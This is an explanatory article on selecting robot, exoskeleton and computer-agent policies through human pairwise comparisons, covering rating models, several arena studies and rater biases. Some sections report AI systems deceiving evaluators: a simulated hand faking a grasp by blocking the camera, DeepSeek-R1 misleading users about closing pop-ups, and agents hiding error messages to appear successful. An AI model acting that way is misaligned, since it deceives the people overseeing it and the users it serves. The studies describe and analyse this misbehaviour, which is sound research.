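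A race doesn't resolve cycles. The paper proves that, given enough runs, the chosen policies are very likely to include the *Smith set* or come from within it. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members all beat every policy outside it. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the Smith set is the entire pool, so a race for a single winner could return any of the three. *Exploiting Transitivity for Top-k Selection with Score-Based Dueling Bandits* (2020) describes other racing methods that use Borda scores, but Ana, Ben and Cleo would tie on those scores.

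### Starting from an imperfect rater's answers

Organisers may already have a set of comparisons from an earlier project, made by someone who was careless or didn't fully understand what the users want. Instead of discarding these answers or trusting them completely, Agnihotri and colleagues use them as a starting point for new questions. Their method, PSPL, which they presented at the AISTATS conference in 2026, uses the Bradley-Terry model and describes the rater's competence with two numbers. One is the rationality coefficient β, which is high for a careful rater. The other, λ, is high for a knowledgeable rater, whose idea of the right weights is close to the truth:

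ϑ = θ + random error of size 1/λ

Here θ is the true set of weights, and ϑ is the set that the rater believes in.

Mistakes due to a low β average out as answers accumulate, but errors caused by a wrong belief don't. Suppose the users consider a spilled millilitre as bad as 2.2 seconds of waiting, which makes the steady policy best, but a technician who answers for them thinks the figure is 2.6. The technician's answers will favour the gentle policy however many there are.

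PSPL first uses the N old comparisons to form a probability distribution over the weights and over how actions change the state. Each new question compares one run from each of two policies sampled using this distribution, and the answer updates the distribution. After K questions, PSPL returns the best policy for the most probable weights and state changes.

The paper proves a bound on simple regret. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

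simple regret ≤ √(δ₂ S²AH³ / K)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a run. The factor δ₂ stands for the chance that the old answers lead to a poor policy, and it shrinks exponentially as N grows. Asking four times as many new questions halves the bound.

The way the bound depends on the rater is less convincing. For a fixed λ, the bound goes to zero as the old answers accumulate, even though unlimited answers from the technician would reveal only what the technician believes. The formula also gives the rater a smaller chance of error as λ falls, which is the opposite of the paper's claim about knowledgeable raters.

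The experiments give more direct support. In RiverSwim, where an agent has to swim against a current, and in Mountain Car, PSPL had lower simple regret than two earlier methods. Simulated raters provided all the answers, and each result averages five runs. One of the earlier methods could not use the old comparisons, so it started at a disadvantage. PSPL's regret fell as the old dataset grew and as the simulated rater became more careful or more knowledgeable.

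PSPL needs values for β and λ. The organisers can estimate β from the old data, but according to the paper, λ can't really be estimated from a single task. When the researchers gave PSPL wrong values, it did worse but still beat the other methods. They also tried it on image generation, starting from a public dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between images. They treated the 50 steps that produce an image as a trajectory. On automatic measures of image quality, PSPL scored higher than the one earlier method they tested, but this doesn't show that people preferred its images.

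### Noise or disagreement?

A 60% win rate for policy A over policy B could mean that every rater slightly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time, or that 60% of raters always pick A and the other 40% always pick B. In the first case, the policies are nearly equal, so the choice hardly matters. In the second, choosing A could leave 40% of raters with a robot they strongly dislike.

To tell whether a 60–40 split comes from noise or from disagreement between raters, the organisers have to ask the same people about the same pair again, after long enough that they won't simply repeat a remembered answer. Each person's two answers will match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) if the split is all noise, and always if it is all disagreement.

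Disagreement also affects the sample size. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent answers, and 738 answers from ten people with firm opinions provide only ten independent opinions. If seven of the ten prefer A, the pooled win rate is 70%, and according to the table above, 47 answers would have been enough. Yet if opinion in the wider population were evenly split, a random group of ten would include seven or more people who prefer A about 17% of the time. To learn about a population, the organisers need to recruit more raters rather than collect more answers from the same ones.

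Real raters differ in what they want from a robot. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) learned individual users' preferences for how a simulated car should drive and how a robot should toss objects. The driving preferences were similar overall but fell into two groups, with two users apparently favouring a more aggressive style. The tossing preferences fell into four groups. Averaging the preferences of such groups may produce a result that doesn't suit any of the users.

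Pooling raters' comparisons makes sense when the raters are judging the same thing and differ mainly by mistake, for example when they say which robot spilled less. Giving careful raters more weight also makes sense then. This weighting is risky when raters have different tastes, because a model built on the assumption that everyone agrees will count a minority's honest answers as errors.

When raters want different things and can each have their own policy, pooling their preferences is usually wrong. Suppose half of the households consider a spilled millilitre as bad as 1 second of waiting, and the other half consider it as bad as 4 seconds. Averaging their utilities gives everyone the gentle policy, with a score of −30. If each half gets its own best policy instead, the first half gets the fast one and scores −20, a gain of 10 points, while the second half keeps the gentle one and loses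 nothing.

If everyone has to share one policy, the organisers need an explicit rule for settling disagreements. Adding up utilities is difficult because comparisons don't show whether one person's strong preference is as strong as another's. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids this problem by using voting rules, which need only each person's ranking. Nobody can list infinitely many policies in order, so the paper represents each policy as a point in a geometric shape, according to how often it takes each action in each state. A policy's rank for a person is the share of the shape's volume made up of policies that person likes less. The organisers can then use the Borda count, or approval voting, in which each person approves every policy above a certain rank and the policy with the most approvals wins.

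## Human comparisons of robots, exoskeletons and game agents

Researchers have used human comparisons to choose among policies for robot arms, walking exoskeletons, Minecraft agents and programs that operate a computer. Some looked for the policy that does best across many raters and tasks, while others looked for the one that suits a particular person, who is then the only rater.

### Seven policies in seven laboratories

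In *RoboArena*, evaluators at seven academic institutions compared seven general-purpose policies on the same model of robot arm. Each comparison went like this:

1. The evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and keeps their names secret.
2. The evaluator arranges some objects in front of the robot and writes a task, such as putting the yellow ducks in a mug.
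3. The robot runs one policy until it finishes or runs out of time. The evaluator then restores the scene as closely as possible, and the robot runs the other policy.
4. The evaluator gives each run a progress score, picks the policy they prefer, and explains why.

Evaluators can use any room, objects and task they like, as long as the two runs within a comparison match. Conventional robot tests instead repeat a short list of tasks under conditions kept as constant as possible. The paper's baseline, a conventional test, has 17 tasks and 44 runs per policy.

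Evaluators earn a credit for each comparison, which they can use to have other people test their own policies. An evaluator may therefore have a policy in the pool, so hiding the names matters. A developer might still recognise their own policy by the way it moves, and the paper includes no test of what happens if evaluators deliberately give misleading answers.

The evaluators made 612 comparisons. After each one, they ran the other five policies on the same task and scored their progress, for a total of 4,284 runs (612 × 7). The paper ranks the policies by their average progress over all runs and calls this ranking the *oracle*. Rankings based on the comparisons correlated better with the oracle than the conventional test's ranking did. About 100 comparisons, or about five for each of the 21 possible pairs, were enough for a good ranking.

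The oracle favors the comparisons because both use the same tasks, scenes and evaluators. The conventional test used different tasks, so it could rank the policies correctly for those tasks and still disagree with the oracle. The experiment does show that comparing two policies at a time on a wide mix of tasks gives nearly the same ranking as running all seven on that mix, with far fewer runs.

### When progress scores are equal

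Evaluators sometimes gave two runs the same progress score but clearly preferred one of them. In one case, both policies moved a computer mouse to the right place, but only one succeeded on the first try. In another, both put a cup on the table, then one returned to its starting position while the other kept grabbing the cup.

This appears to have been fairly uncommon, although *RoboArena* describes it as happening regularly. Preferences and progress scores disagreed in 11% of comparisons, or about 67 of 612, and that count also includes cases where the evaluator preferred the run with the lower score.

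The oracle can't show whether these preferences improve the ranking, because it contains only progress scores. Suppose two policies make equal progress on average, but one hesitates so much that evaluators usually prefer the other. A ranking based on preferences would put the hesitant policy lower, and this would count as an error when compared with the oracle. To test whether preferences rank policies better, researchers would need a separate measure of what people want, such as which policy they still choose after using both for a month.

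### Allowing for easy and hard tasks

Evaluators who choose their own tasks will pick some that every policy can do and some that none can. *RoboArena* therefore extends the Bradley-Terry model with hidden groups of tasks, which it calls buckets:

P(A over B) = Σₜ νₜ · q_A,t · (1 − q_B,t)

q_A,t = σ(θ_A + ψ_A,t − τₜ)

Here νₜ is the share of comparisons in bucket t, and q_A,t is the chance that policy A solves a task in that bucket. That chance depends on the policy's overall ability θ_A, the bucket's difficulty τₜ, and an offset ψ_A,t for tasks at which the policy is unusually good or bad. σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The formula treats a win for A as a case where A solves the task and B doesn't.

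Suppose A has an ability of 1, B has an ability of 0, and neither has any special strengths:

| Task difficulty | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both get the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (easy) | 1.8% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| 0 (medium) | 36.6% | 13.4% | 50.0% |
| 4 (hard) | 4.7% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

On very easy or very hard tasks, the policies usually both succeed or both fail. When exactly one succeeds, it is A 2.7 times as often as B, whatever the difficulty, which is the same ratio that ordinary Bradley-Terry gives for a difference of 1. Difficulty alone therefore changes how many comparisons are informative, but not which policy they favour. The offsets allow A to be better at some tasks and B at others.

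The task-aware version came closest to the oracle, ahead of ordinary Bradley-Terry and of Elo, the rating system used in chess, though it is less clear why. The model is fitted only to which policies were compared and the result of each comparison, with no information about the tasks. For seven policies, this means a count of wins, losses and ties for each of 21 pairs. The default of 60 buckets gives the model 420 offsets to fit to those counts, so many different sets of buckets would fit equally well, and the buckets may not correspond to real groups of tasks. The model also penalizes large abilities and offsets, which may account for some of the improvement.

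The final ranking uses only the overall abilities, so it doesn't show which tasks each policy does well or badly. To recover some of this detail, a language model summarised the evaluators' written explanations. According to the summary, the strongest policy did well at picking things up and putting them down, but it lost or tied most comparisons that involved wiping or stirring, and it was worse than its rivals at opening and closing things. Someone who wants a robot to wipe the table might therefore do better with a lower-ranked policy.

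### Ranking by success at 124 sites

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was a much larger study. Between 17 September and 28 October, it collected 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, libraries, homes, food courts and factories. The team hired up to 30 full-time operators to run the robots, whereas the evaluators in *RoboArena* were researchers. The study compared five policies designed for robots, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, with three general-purpose AI models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The general-purpose models had no training on these robots. They used the camera images to choose a target position for the joints, and received new images after each movement.

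As in the earlier study, operators compared two anonymous systems on the same task and recorded which they preferred. But the main ranking doesn't use these preferences. It uses only whether each system completed the task, in what Nguyen and colleagues call a *difficulty-calibrated Rasch* model. The Rasch model comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

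P(success) = σ(θ_p − βₜ)

Here θ_p is the ability of system p and βₜ is the difficulty of task t. Nearly every comparison used a new task, so most tasks have only two runs from which to estimate their difficulty. Operators therefore also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The model assumes that the difficulties of tasks with the same rating cluster around an average, and that this average rises with the rating. It estimates the averages from the results, so the increase in difficulty from a rating of 3 to 4 can be smaller than the increase from 8 to 9.

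The difficulty ratings matter most when both systems get the same result. Two systems that both succeed at a task rated 9 earn more credit than two that both succeed at a task rated 2. However, operators recorded the rating together with their verdict on the two runs. An operator who has just watched two robots fail may be more likely to rate the task as hard, which reduces the model's penalty for the failure.

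Comparing systems only by whether they succeed also discards most of the information in a comparison when success is rare. In six task categories, including stacking and folding, no system completed more than 13% of its tasks. If two systems each succeed 10% of the time, independently, both fail in 81% of comparisons and exactly one succeeds in only 18%. Diaz (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, found the same problem across a range of benchmarks for AI agents. Scoring runs only by final success produced ties in about 75% of comparisons. Using a formula that also included how early each run made progress reduced this to about 35%, though the preferences came from the formula rather than from people.

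The progress scores in the robot study separated the systems more often. In 901 comparisons between a general-purpose model and a robot policy, the general-purpose model made more progress in 394, the robot policy made more in 265, and they tied in 242, or 27%. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 made 12.1 percentage points more progress than the robot policies it faced, GPT-6 Astra made 11.0 points more, and Grok 4.7 made 7.5 points less. In the success-based ranking, GPT-6 Astra came first on the Franka, a research-grade arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first on the cheaper SO-101 arm and the two-armed Bimanual-YAM.

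The recorded preferences could help break the remaining ties, since operators can prefer one failed run to another. They could also show whether operators prefer the systems that succeed most often. A robot that completes slightly more tasks but knocks things over on the way would do well in the current ranking but badly in one based on preferences.

### How many comparisons a stable ranking needs

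Nguyen and colleagues checked their ranking by repeatedly splitting the sites into random halves and fitting the model to each half. On the Franka and the Bimanual-YAM, the two fits gave the same order for about 85% of pairs of systems. On the SO-101, they gave the same order for only 59%, when guessing would give 50%. Either the systems are nearly equal on that robot or their order depends heavily on the site. Either way, organisers should be reluctant to name a winner from the SO-101 results.

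The study also tested a way to choose which systems should meet next. After some initial comparisons, *active matchmaking* picks each pair with a probability proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

Here v is the estimated variance of the pair's results and n is the number of times the pair has met. The formula estimates how much one more meeting would reduce the uncertainty about that pair. If v is the same for two pairs, a pair that has met 4 times is about 100 times as likely to be chosen as one that has met 100 times.

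With active matchmaking, the ranking agreed with the full-data ranking on about 90% of pairs after 400 to 500 comparisons, while random matching needed about 1,000. Active matchmaking therefore required about 500 to 600 fewer comparisons, each of which involves setting up a scene and running a robot twice.

"Agreement" here means agreement with the study's own final ranking, which any sample will approach as it grows towards the full dataset. If the difficulty ratings biased that ranking, for example, this test would not detect it. At 90% agreement, about three of the 28 pairs among the eight systems are still in the wrong order, and one of those could be the top two. Random samples needed 1,123 comparisons to reach 90% agreement and 4,755 to reach 95%.

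Active matchmaking also uses trials to rank the worst systems against each other. Organisers who need only a winner could save more trials by dropping weak candidates early, as racing methods do.

### When fine-tuning reverses the order

Developers often adapt a general policy to their own tasks before using it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by *fine-tuning* the five robot policies, or training them further on new examples. Each policy received the same 100 demonstrations of a task and then attempted it 25 times. Each of four robots had five tasks.

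On the three robots that both parts of the study covered, the order after fine-tuning had little to do with the order before:

| Robot | Pairs of policies in the same order, out of 10 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | 4 | −0.20 |
| Franka | 3 | −0.40 |
| Bimanual-YAM | 6 | 0.20 |

Two unrelated rankings would agree on 5 of the 10 pairs on average. On the Franka, π₀.₅ ranked last of the five policies without fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, it ranked first and completed 84% of its tasks, while G0.5 fell from second place to last and completed 16%.

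Fine-tuning may not be the only cause. The two parts of the study also used different tasks and different starting versions of the policies, and one part ranked them by success while the other ranked them by progress. With only five policies, chance also has a large effect on the rankings. Still, an organisation that relied on the first ranking to choose a policy to fine-tune for the Franka would have picked the wrong one. It would do better to fine-tune several candidates and compare the results.

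Even among fine-tuned policies, the best choice depends on the task. On the Franka, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in its holder. MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer far enough but put the marker away in 88% of trials. On the Unitree G1, a walking humanoid robot, none of the five policies completed any task, so they would tie on success rate, but their average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

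### When the rater wears the robot

A pooled ranking is of limited use to someone who needs a robot that suits their own body. A lower-body exoskeleton, for example, is a wearable robot that can move the legs of someone who has difficulty walking. Only the wearer can feel whether a way of walking is comfortable, so an observer has to guess.

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, worked with Atalante, an exoskeleton with 12 powered joints. A method that researchers had originally designed for two-legged robots could already give it stable walking patterns, or *gaits*, but there was no known formula for a comfortable one. The team calculated a library of gaits in advance, so the candidate pool contained only gaits designed to keep the exoskeleton stable. Their algorithm, CoSpar, searches the library as follows:

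1. It keeps a Gaussian-process belief about how much the wearer values each gait.
2. It draws one possible utility function at random from this belief and selects the gait that scores highest under it.
3. The wearer walks with that gait and says whether it felt better or worse than the previous one. They can also say that they have no preference.
4. The wearer can suggest a change, such as a longer step. The algorithm records the suggested gait as better than the one they just tried, and can give this suggestion less weight than a direct comparison.
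5. It updates the belief and returns to step 2.

Comparing each gait with the previous one takes about half as much walking per comparison as trying gaits in separate pairs. In 150 trials, the wearer can make 149 comparisons instead of 75. In simulations with 150 trials and a library of 900 gaits, separate pairs led to the slowest learning, and suggestions from the simulated wearer helped in every version of the method. Tucker and colleagues expect that comparing each gait with several earlier ones would save even more trials, as long as the wearer can remember them accurately.

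Over time, CoSpar concentrates on gaits that the wearer seems to like. It therefore learns little about the bad ones, but this suits its purpose and spares the wearer from walking uncomfortably just to improve the estimate.

In one experiment, three people used CoSpar to find their preferred step length. After 20 trials, each of them tried and ranked three gaits without knowing which one the algorithm had recommended. The algorithm chose similar but distinct step lengths for the three people, and Tucker and colleagues report that it consistently found settings the wearers preferred. The blind ranking tests the choice directly with the person who will use the policy, but three people are too few to show how often the method would fail.

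Step length is only one of a gait's many settings. Ten possible values for each of six settings would give a million gaits, too many to consider one by one. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extended the method to six settings by combining it with a technique for searching large spaces, and tried it with six able-bodied people. People with weak or paralysed legs may find different gaits comfortable, so they would need to compare gaits themselves.

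*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) checks its result in a different way. People walked on a treadmill at 1.1 metres per second while an exoskeleton assisted their hips. They spent 10 minutes getting used to it, then made 12 comparisons between patterns of assistance. After a rest, they compared the pattern the algorithm had chosen with slightly altered versions of it.

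If people can't tell the chosen pattern from the altered ones, they should pick it about half the time, so a clear majority for it would confirm that the algorithm had found a good setting. But this test only compares the chosen pattern with similar ones, so the wearer would never try a very different pattern that might be better. The blind ranking by Tucker and colleagues is similarly limited because it covers only three gaits.

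The exoskeleton algorithm used only twelve comparisons, but it had to learn just one person's preferences among a few settings. This doesn't show that a dozen comparisons are enough to choose a household robot. The largest robot study used 5,699 because it had to average over thousands of tasks and places.

Developers could in principle give the algorithm a starting point by training a model on many other people's preferences. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) considers this option but rejects it because the data are expensive to collect. It instead builds on the Gaussian-process approach, which needs only the current wearer's answers.

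Raters who take part in a task may also care about things that an observer would overlook. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people chose between pairs of AI partners in a task that scored the person and the AI separately. They tended to choose partners whose scores were close to their own, though they minded a gap less when they were ahead. An observer who saw only the scores might have picked the partner that earned the most.

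### Minecraft players with no score

The BASALT contests used human comparisons because nobody had a good formula for scoring the tasks. Entrants built agents that played Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build with blocks. The tasks were to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house.

*Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the organisers recorded videos of each agent, then showed paid raters two agents attempting the same task in the same generated world. They fed the answers into TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft uses for online games. TrueSkill gives each player an estimated skill and a measure of uncertainty, and updates both after each match. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers had planned to choose informative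 matches and stop once the ranking was reasonably stable. Reaching that stability took thousands of comparisons.

The organisers calculated separate scores for each task, put them on a common scale and averaged them. These are some of the results from the 2022 contest, as given in *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024):

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
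|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| ZIP (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Lower-scoring human expert | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Simple imitation of human play | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |

The comparisons clearly separated the human experts from the agents. They also put GoUp well ahead of the other teams, although it relied partly on hand-written scripts. Second place is much less certain, because without the cave task ZIP's average would fall slightly below voggite's. The choice between ZIP and voggite therefore depends on how much weight each task gets, which the raters were not asked about.

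The winner also depends on what the organisers ask. According to *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), raters in 2022 answered two questions about each pair of videos: which agent solved the task or came closer, and how human-like each agent seemed. The organisers combined both answers into one score. An agent that builds a good pen with machine-like movements could then score the same as one that moves like a human but builds a poor pen.

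One team in the 2021 contest kept such judgments separate in its own comparisons of four types of agent. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (2021) asked people three questions about each pair of videos and calculated a separate TrueSkill score for each question. With separate scores, developers can see that they have to decide how much each quality matters.

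### Agents that use a computer

Agents that operate a computer are easier to compare fairly than robots, because software can copy the starting conditions exactly. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let a person set up a virtual computer with their own files and websites, then write a task. Two anonymous agents attempted the task at the same time on identical copies of that computer. The person watched recordings of both, picked the better agent or declared a tie, and judged whether each had completed the task correctly.

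The study collected 3,418 votes. After removing unsuitable tasks, invalid answers and the weakest agents, the team had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents from 2024 and 2025. To check the labels, three other people judged a sample of 100 recordings. Their agreement was 0.72 on preferences and 0.78 on correctness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with a rating of 1,167, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 1,140. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means Claude Sonnet 4 would win only about 54% of their head-to-head matchups. Both also completed about 52% of their tasks, so someone choosing between them could reasonably decide on price.

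Correctness influenced people's preferences most, so success scores and preference scores mostly agree here. When both agents were correct, people did not consistently prefer the one that was faster or used fewer steps. But when Wang and colleagues examined 100 cases more closely, they found that people sometimes preferred an agent that failed if it had understood the request, made some progress or tried to correct its mistakes.

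Agents could also stop and ask the person a question. Those that asked once or twice won more often than those that asked nothing or asked repeatedly. This is a correlation, and agents that know when to ask may also be better at the rest of the task, so making a weak agent ask more questions won't necessarily make people like it.

The ranking depends on the tasks here too. Wang and colleagues divided 1,000 of the users' tasks into those that resembled OSWorld, a standard test for such agents, and those that didn't, and got a different order for each group. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click and type, had a reported success rate of 60.1% on a version of OSWorld. In the arena it completed 41.8% of its tasks and came fifth, though on only 110 votes. It did well on technical tasks such as debugging, so a programmer might still prefer it to the overall winner, but it often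 chose the wrong tool for everyday tasks.

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, looked at why raters disagree about such agents. It collected 109 comparisons of five language models that browsed the web for users, then had new raters judge some of the same runs. The new raters' majority verdict matched the original user's answer only 63.2% of the time. Excluding ties raised this to 100%, and raised agreement between individual raters from 57.6% to 83%. Raters mostly agreed about which agent was better but disagreed about how large a difference had to be before it counted, which is the threshold τ in the response model for "no difference" answers. A model with a single threshold for everyone would be wrong about many of these ties.

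Each of the five models appeared in only about 44 of the 109 comparisons, too few to separate models of similar quality. DeepSeek-R1 came first, even though it was the only one that couldn't see screenshots of the pages it visited. In later tests with pop-up banners, it consistently misled users about having closed them. Users in the main study saw each agent's written answer along with an animation of its steps, so DeepSeek-R1 may have won some comparisons because of its answers rather than its actions.

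## Why judgments of behaviour go wrong, and what improves them

A household that would rather own the gentle cup policy may still pick the fast one in a particular comparison. Such mistakes average out over enough questions if they are random. But if most raters make the same mistake, for example because none of them can see the floor, asking more questions only makes the organisers more confident in the wrong policy.

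### Pairs that look alike

When two clips look almost the same, the rater has to guess. *PRIMT* (2025) had AI models that can interpret images compare pairs of robot runs, and checked their answers against those of human experts. The models were generally more accurate when the two runs looked more different. The same may be true of people, but this test doesn't show it.

Guessing does little harm if the two runs are about equally good, but it can do a lot when a small visible difference has large consequences. For example, a cup that the robot puts down one centimetre from the edge of the table looks much like a cup five centimetres from the edge, but it is more likely to be knocked off. In that case the rater needs a closer camera to see the difference.

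### Attention to one feature

A person watching a robot can't follow everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* builds this into the Bradley-Terry model by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(A over B) = σ(Σ βₗ wₗ (φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)))

Here φₗ is the amount of feature l in a run, wₗ is how much the rater values it, and βₗ is how much attention the rater gives it. If βₗ is zero, the rater answers as if the feature didn't exist.

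If a household minds a spilled millilitre as much as a second of waiting, with β = 0.1 for both, it values the fast run at −20 and the gentle run at −30, and picks the fast run 73% of the time. If it watches only the floor, it misses the 20-second difference and judges by the 10-millilitre difference alone, so it picks the gentle run 73% of the time. Organisers who assume full attention would then conclude that the household minds a millilitre as much as three seconds.

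Telling raters which feature to watch improved the learned reward in that study, but the study didn't measure how often people overlook a feature without guidance. Participants disagreed about whether they wanted guidance. One found the robot easier to teach after learning what it was unsure about, while another preferred to balance the features without help.

### Order and recency

When two clips play one after the other, the rater compares a fresh memory with an older one. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), participants watched pairs of robot paths this way. They couldn't replay a path or answer until both had finished. The delay prevents raters from choosing after only the first clip, but it doesn't help them remember it.

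Suppose raters who can't decide pick the second clip 60% of the time. A policy whose clip is always shown second would then win 60% of its comparisons against an equally good policy. After 185 comparisons, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality would wrongly favour it. Showing the clips in random order removes this advantage.

When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn a reward, they add a copy of every answer with the two clips swapped, so that the learned reward can't depend on position. But if one policy were nearly always shown second, the wins it gained from that position would still be in the data.

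### Luck and ability

A rater who sees the varying policy deliver a full cup in 12 seconds may mistake luck for a good decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a game to test how people treat luck. In the game, a van can enter a tunnel and come out of another one at random. Entering is sensible when the van is far from its destination but foolish when it is close.

Ten people answered the question "Which path do you prefer?". Their answers matched the change in expected return, which includes luck, 67.8% of the time, and regret, which judges only the decisions, 65.9% of the time. These figures are too close to show whether people forgive bad luck. Ten other people were asked which path reflected better decision-making, and their answers matched regret only 61.2% of the time. The drop wasn't statistically significant, but the new wording clearly didn't make people ignore luck.

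To judge a robot's decision, the rater also needs to know what the robot is capable of. Suppose the robot can save five seconds by taking a route through a narrow gap between a chair and the stove. A rater who believes the robot never bumps into things will prefer this route, but will switch to the longer one after hearing that the robot often clips chairs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which leading participants to hold different beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

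If raters overestimate the robot's abilities, they may favour a route that only a perfect robot could follow safely. Organisers can reduce this risk by giving every rater the same information about the policies, preferably measured failure rates.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

A rater can read the picture correctly and still misjudge the behaviour if the picture is misleading. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that researchers were training to grasp objects through human comparisons. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

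A majority vote wouldn't have caught the problem, because every evaluator saw the same misleading view. Training made it worse by rewarding whatever looked like a grasp. Choosing from a fixed pool doesn't push policies towards exploiting the camera's angle, but if one of 20 policies happens to look good from that angle, evaluators will favour it.

### Raters who see only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically. In their model, the rater sees only some of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the expected returns under that belief:

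P(A over B) = σ(β(Ĝ_A − Ĝ_B))

Ĝ is the return the rater would expect after seeing what the camera showed. With enough answers, the organisers therefore learn which behaviour looks best.

Suppose the camera doesn't cover the area behind the kitchen counter, and any spill is as bad as 40 seconds of waiting. A trusting rater might think a robot behind the counter spills 5% of the time, while a sceptical rater thinks 50%.

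| Policy | True utility | Trusting rater's estimate | Sceptical rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In view, 25 s, never spills | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Behind the counter, 15 s, spills half the time | −35 | −17 | −35 |
| Behind the counter, 15 s, never spills | −15 | −17 | −35 |

If the pool contains only the first two policies, the trusting rater picks the one that spills half the time. That policy looks better to raters than the best policy does, and they overestimate it more. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, though the robot doesn't need to intend to deceive.

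If the pool contains only the first and third policies, the sceptical rater picks the one in view, although the hidden one is 10 seconds faster and just as clean. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the chosen policy performs somewhat worse so that the rater won't underestimate it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting reviewing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

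They prove that when the same events always produce the same picture, a policy that is best in the raters' eyes but not in reality must have at least one of these faults. The reasoning also works for a fixed pool. On average,

apparent utility = true utility + overestimate − underestimate

If evaluators choose a policy that looks better than the best one but is actually worse, they must be overestimating its performance more, or underestimating it less, than they do for the best policy. Overestimating it more is called deceptive inflation, and underestimating it less is called overjustification.

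The organisers could try to correct for this by including the rater's beliefs in the response model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which an agent installs software and can hide error messages or print long logs. The standard method learned the wrong behaviour in all four. The corrected method learned the right behaviour in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

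The corrected method failed in the remaining case because a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. The answers therefore revealed only the average value of the two kinds of installation.

The simulated rater's beliefs were also known exactly. In practice, the organisers would have to find out what each household thinks is happening behind the counter. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about these beliefs cause only small errors in the estimated utility, provided the answers contain enough information to determine the utility.

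### When showing more helps

Extra information helps when it replaces a wrong guess, as the white lines did for the robot hand and a second camera would for the kitchen. A description can also do this. In Lang and colleagues' model, a rater who knew exactly how a policy behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would give accurate answers on average without seeing anything. Telling the household that one policy spills behind the counter in half its runs therefore helps in much the same way as the camera.

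The organisers should give judges the information they need, rather than rely on the robot to reveal it by changing its behaviour. Installing a second camera makes more sense than favouring a policy that carries the cup on a detour past the first one. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent prints a long log to prove that it has installed software, although the user would rather not see the log.

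Showing raters a score is riskier. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the task's own total reward displayed above them. The researchers meant the number as a tiebreaker and encouraged the volunteers not to answer "equal". In some comparisons, most volunteers still chose the lower-scoring clip because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. But volunteers who couldn't decide may simply have picked the clip with the higher score. Organisers who ask people because they don't trust the written reward would then be counting that reward as human judgment.

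A more realistic view can change what people prefer. De Heuvel and colleagues showed 31 people the same robot paths in virtual reality, in a video from above, and in a video from the viewpoint of someone standing nearby. People felt more confident in virtual reality than with either video. When people chose differently in virtual reality and on video, the path they chose on video tended to be shorter, straighter and closer to the person.

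The researchers then trained a policy on the answers from each view. The policy based on virtual reality kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for the policy based on the view from above. The study had no correct answers to check the raters' answers against, so it can't show which view is more accurate. Virtual reality seems better for judging a robot that will pass close to people, because it gives the rater a sense of how near the robot comes.

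### Training raters to fit the response model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing how people answer to fit a response model, whereas organisers usually look for a model that fits the answers. Most of the experiments used the delivery-van game from Knox and colleagues' study. Participants first learned what each event in the game was worth, then compared short clips.

The researchers wanted the answers to follow either regret or partial return, which counts only the reward inside the clip. They tried three changes:

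- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, though nobody told participants to use it. This requires a known reward, so it only shows what is possible.
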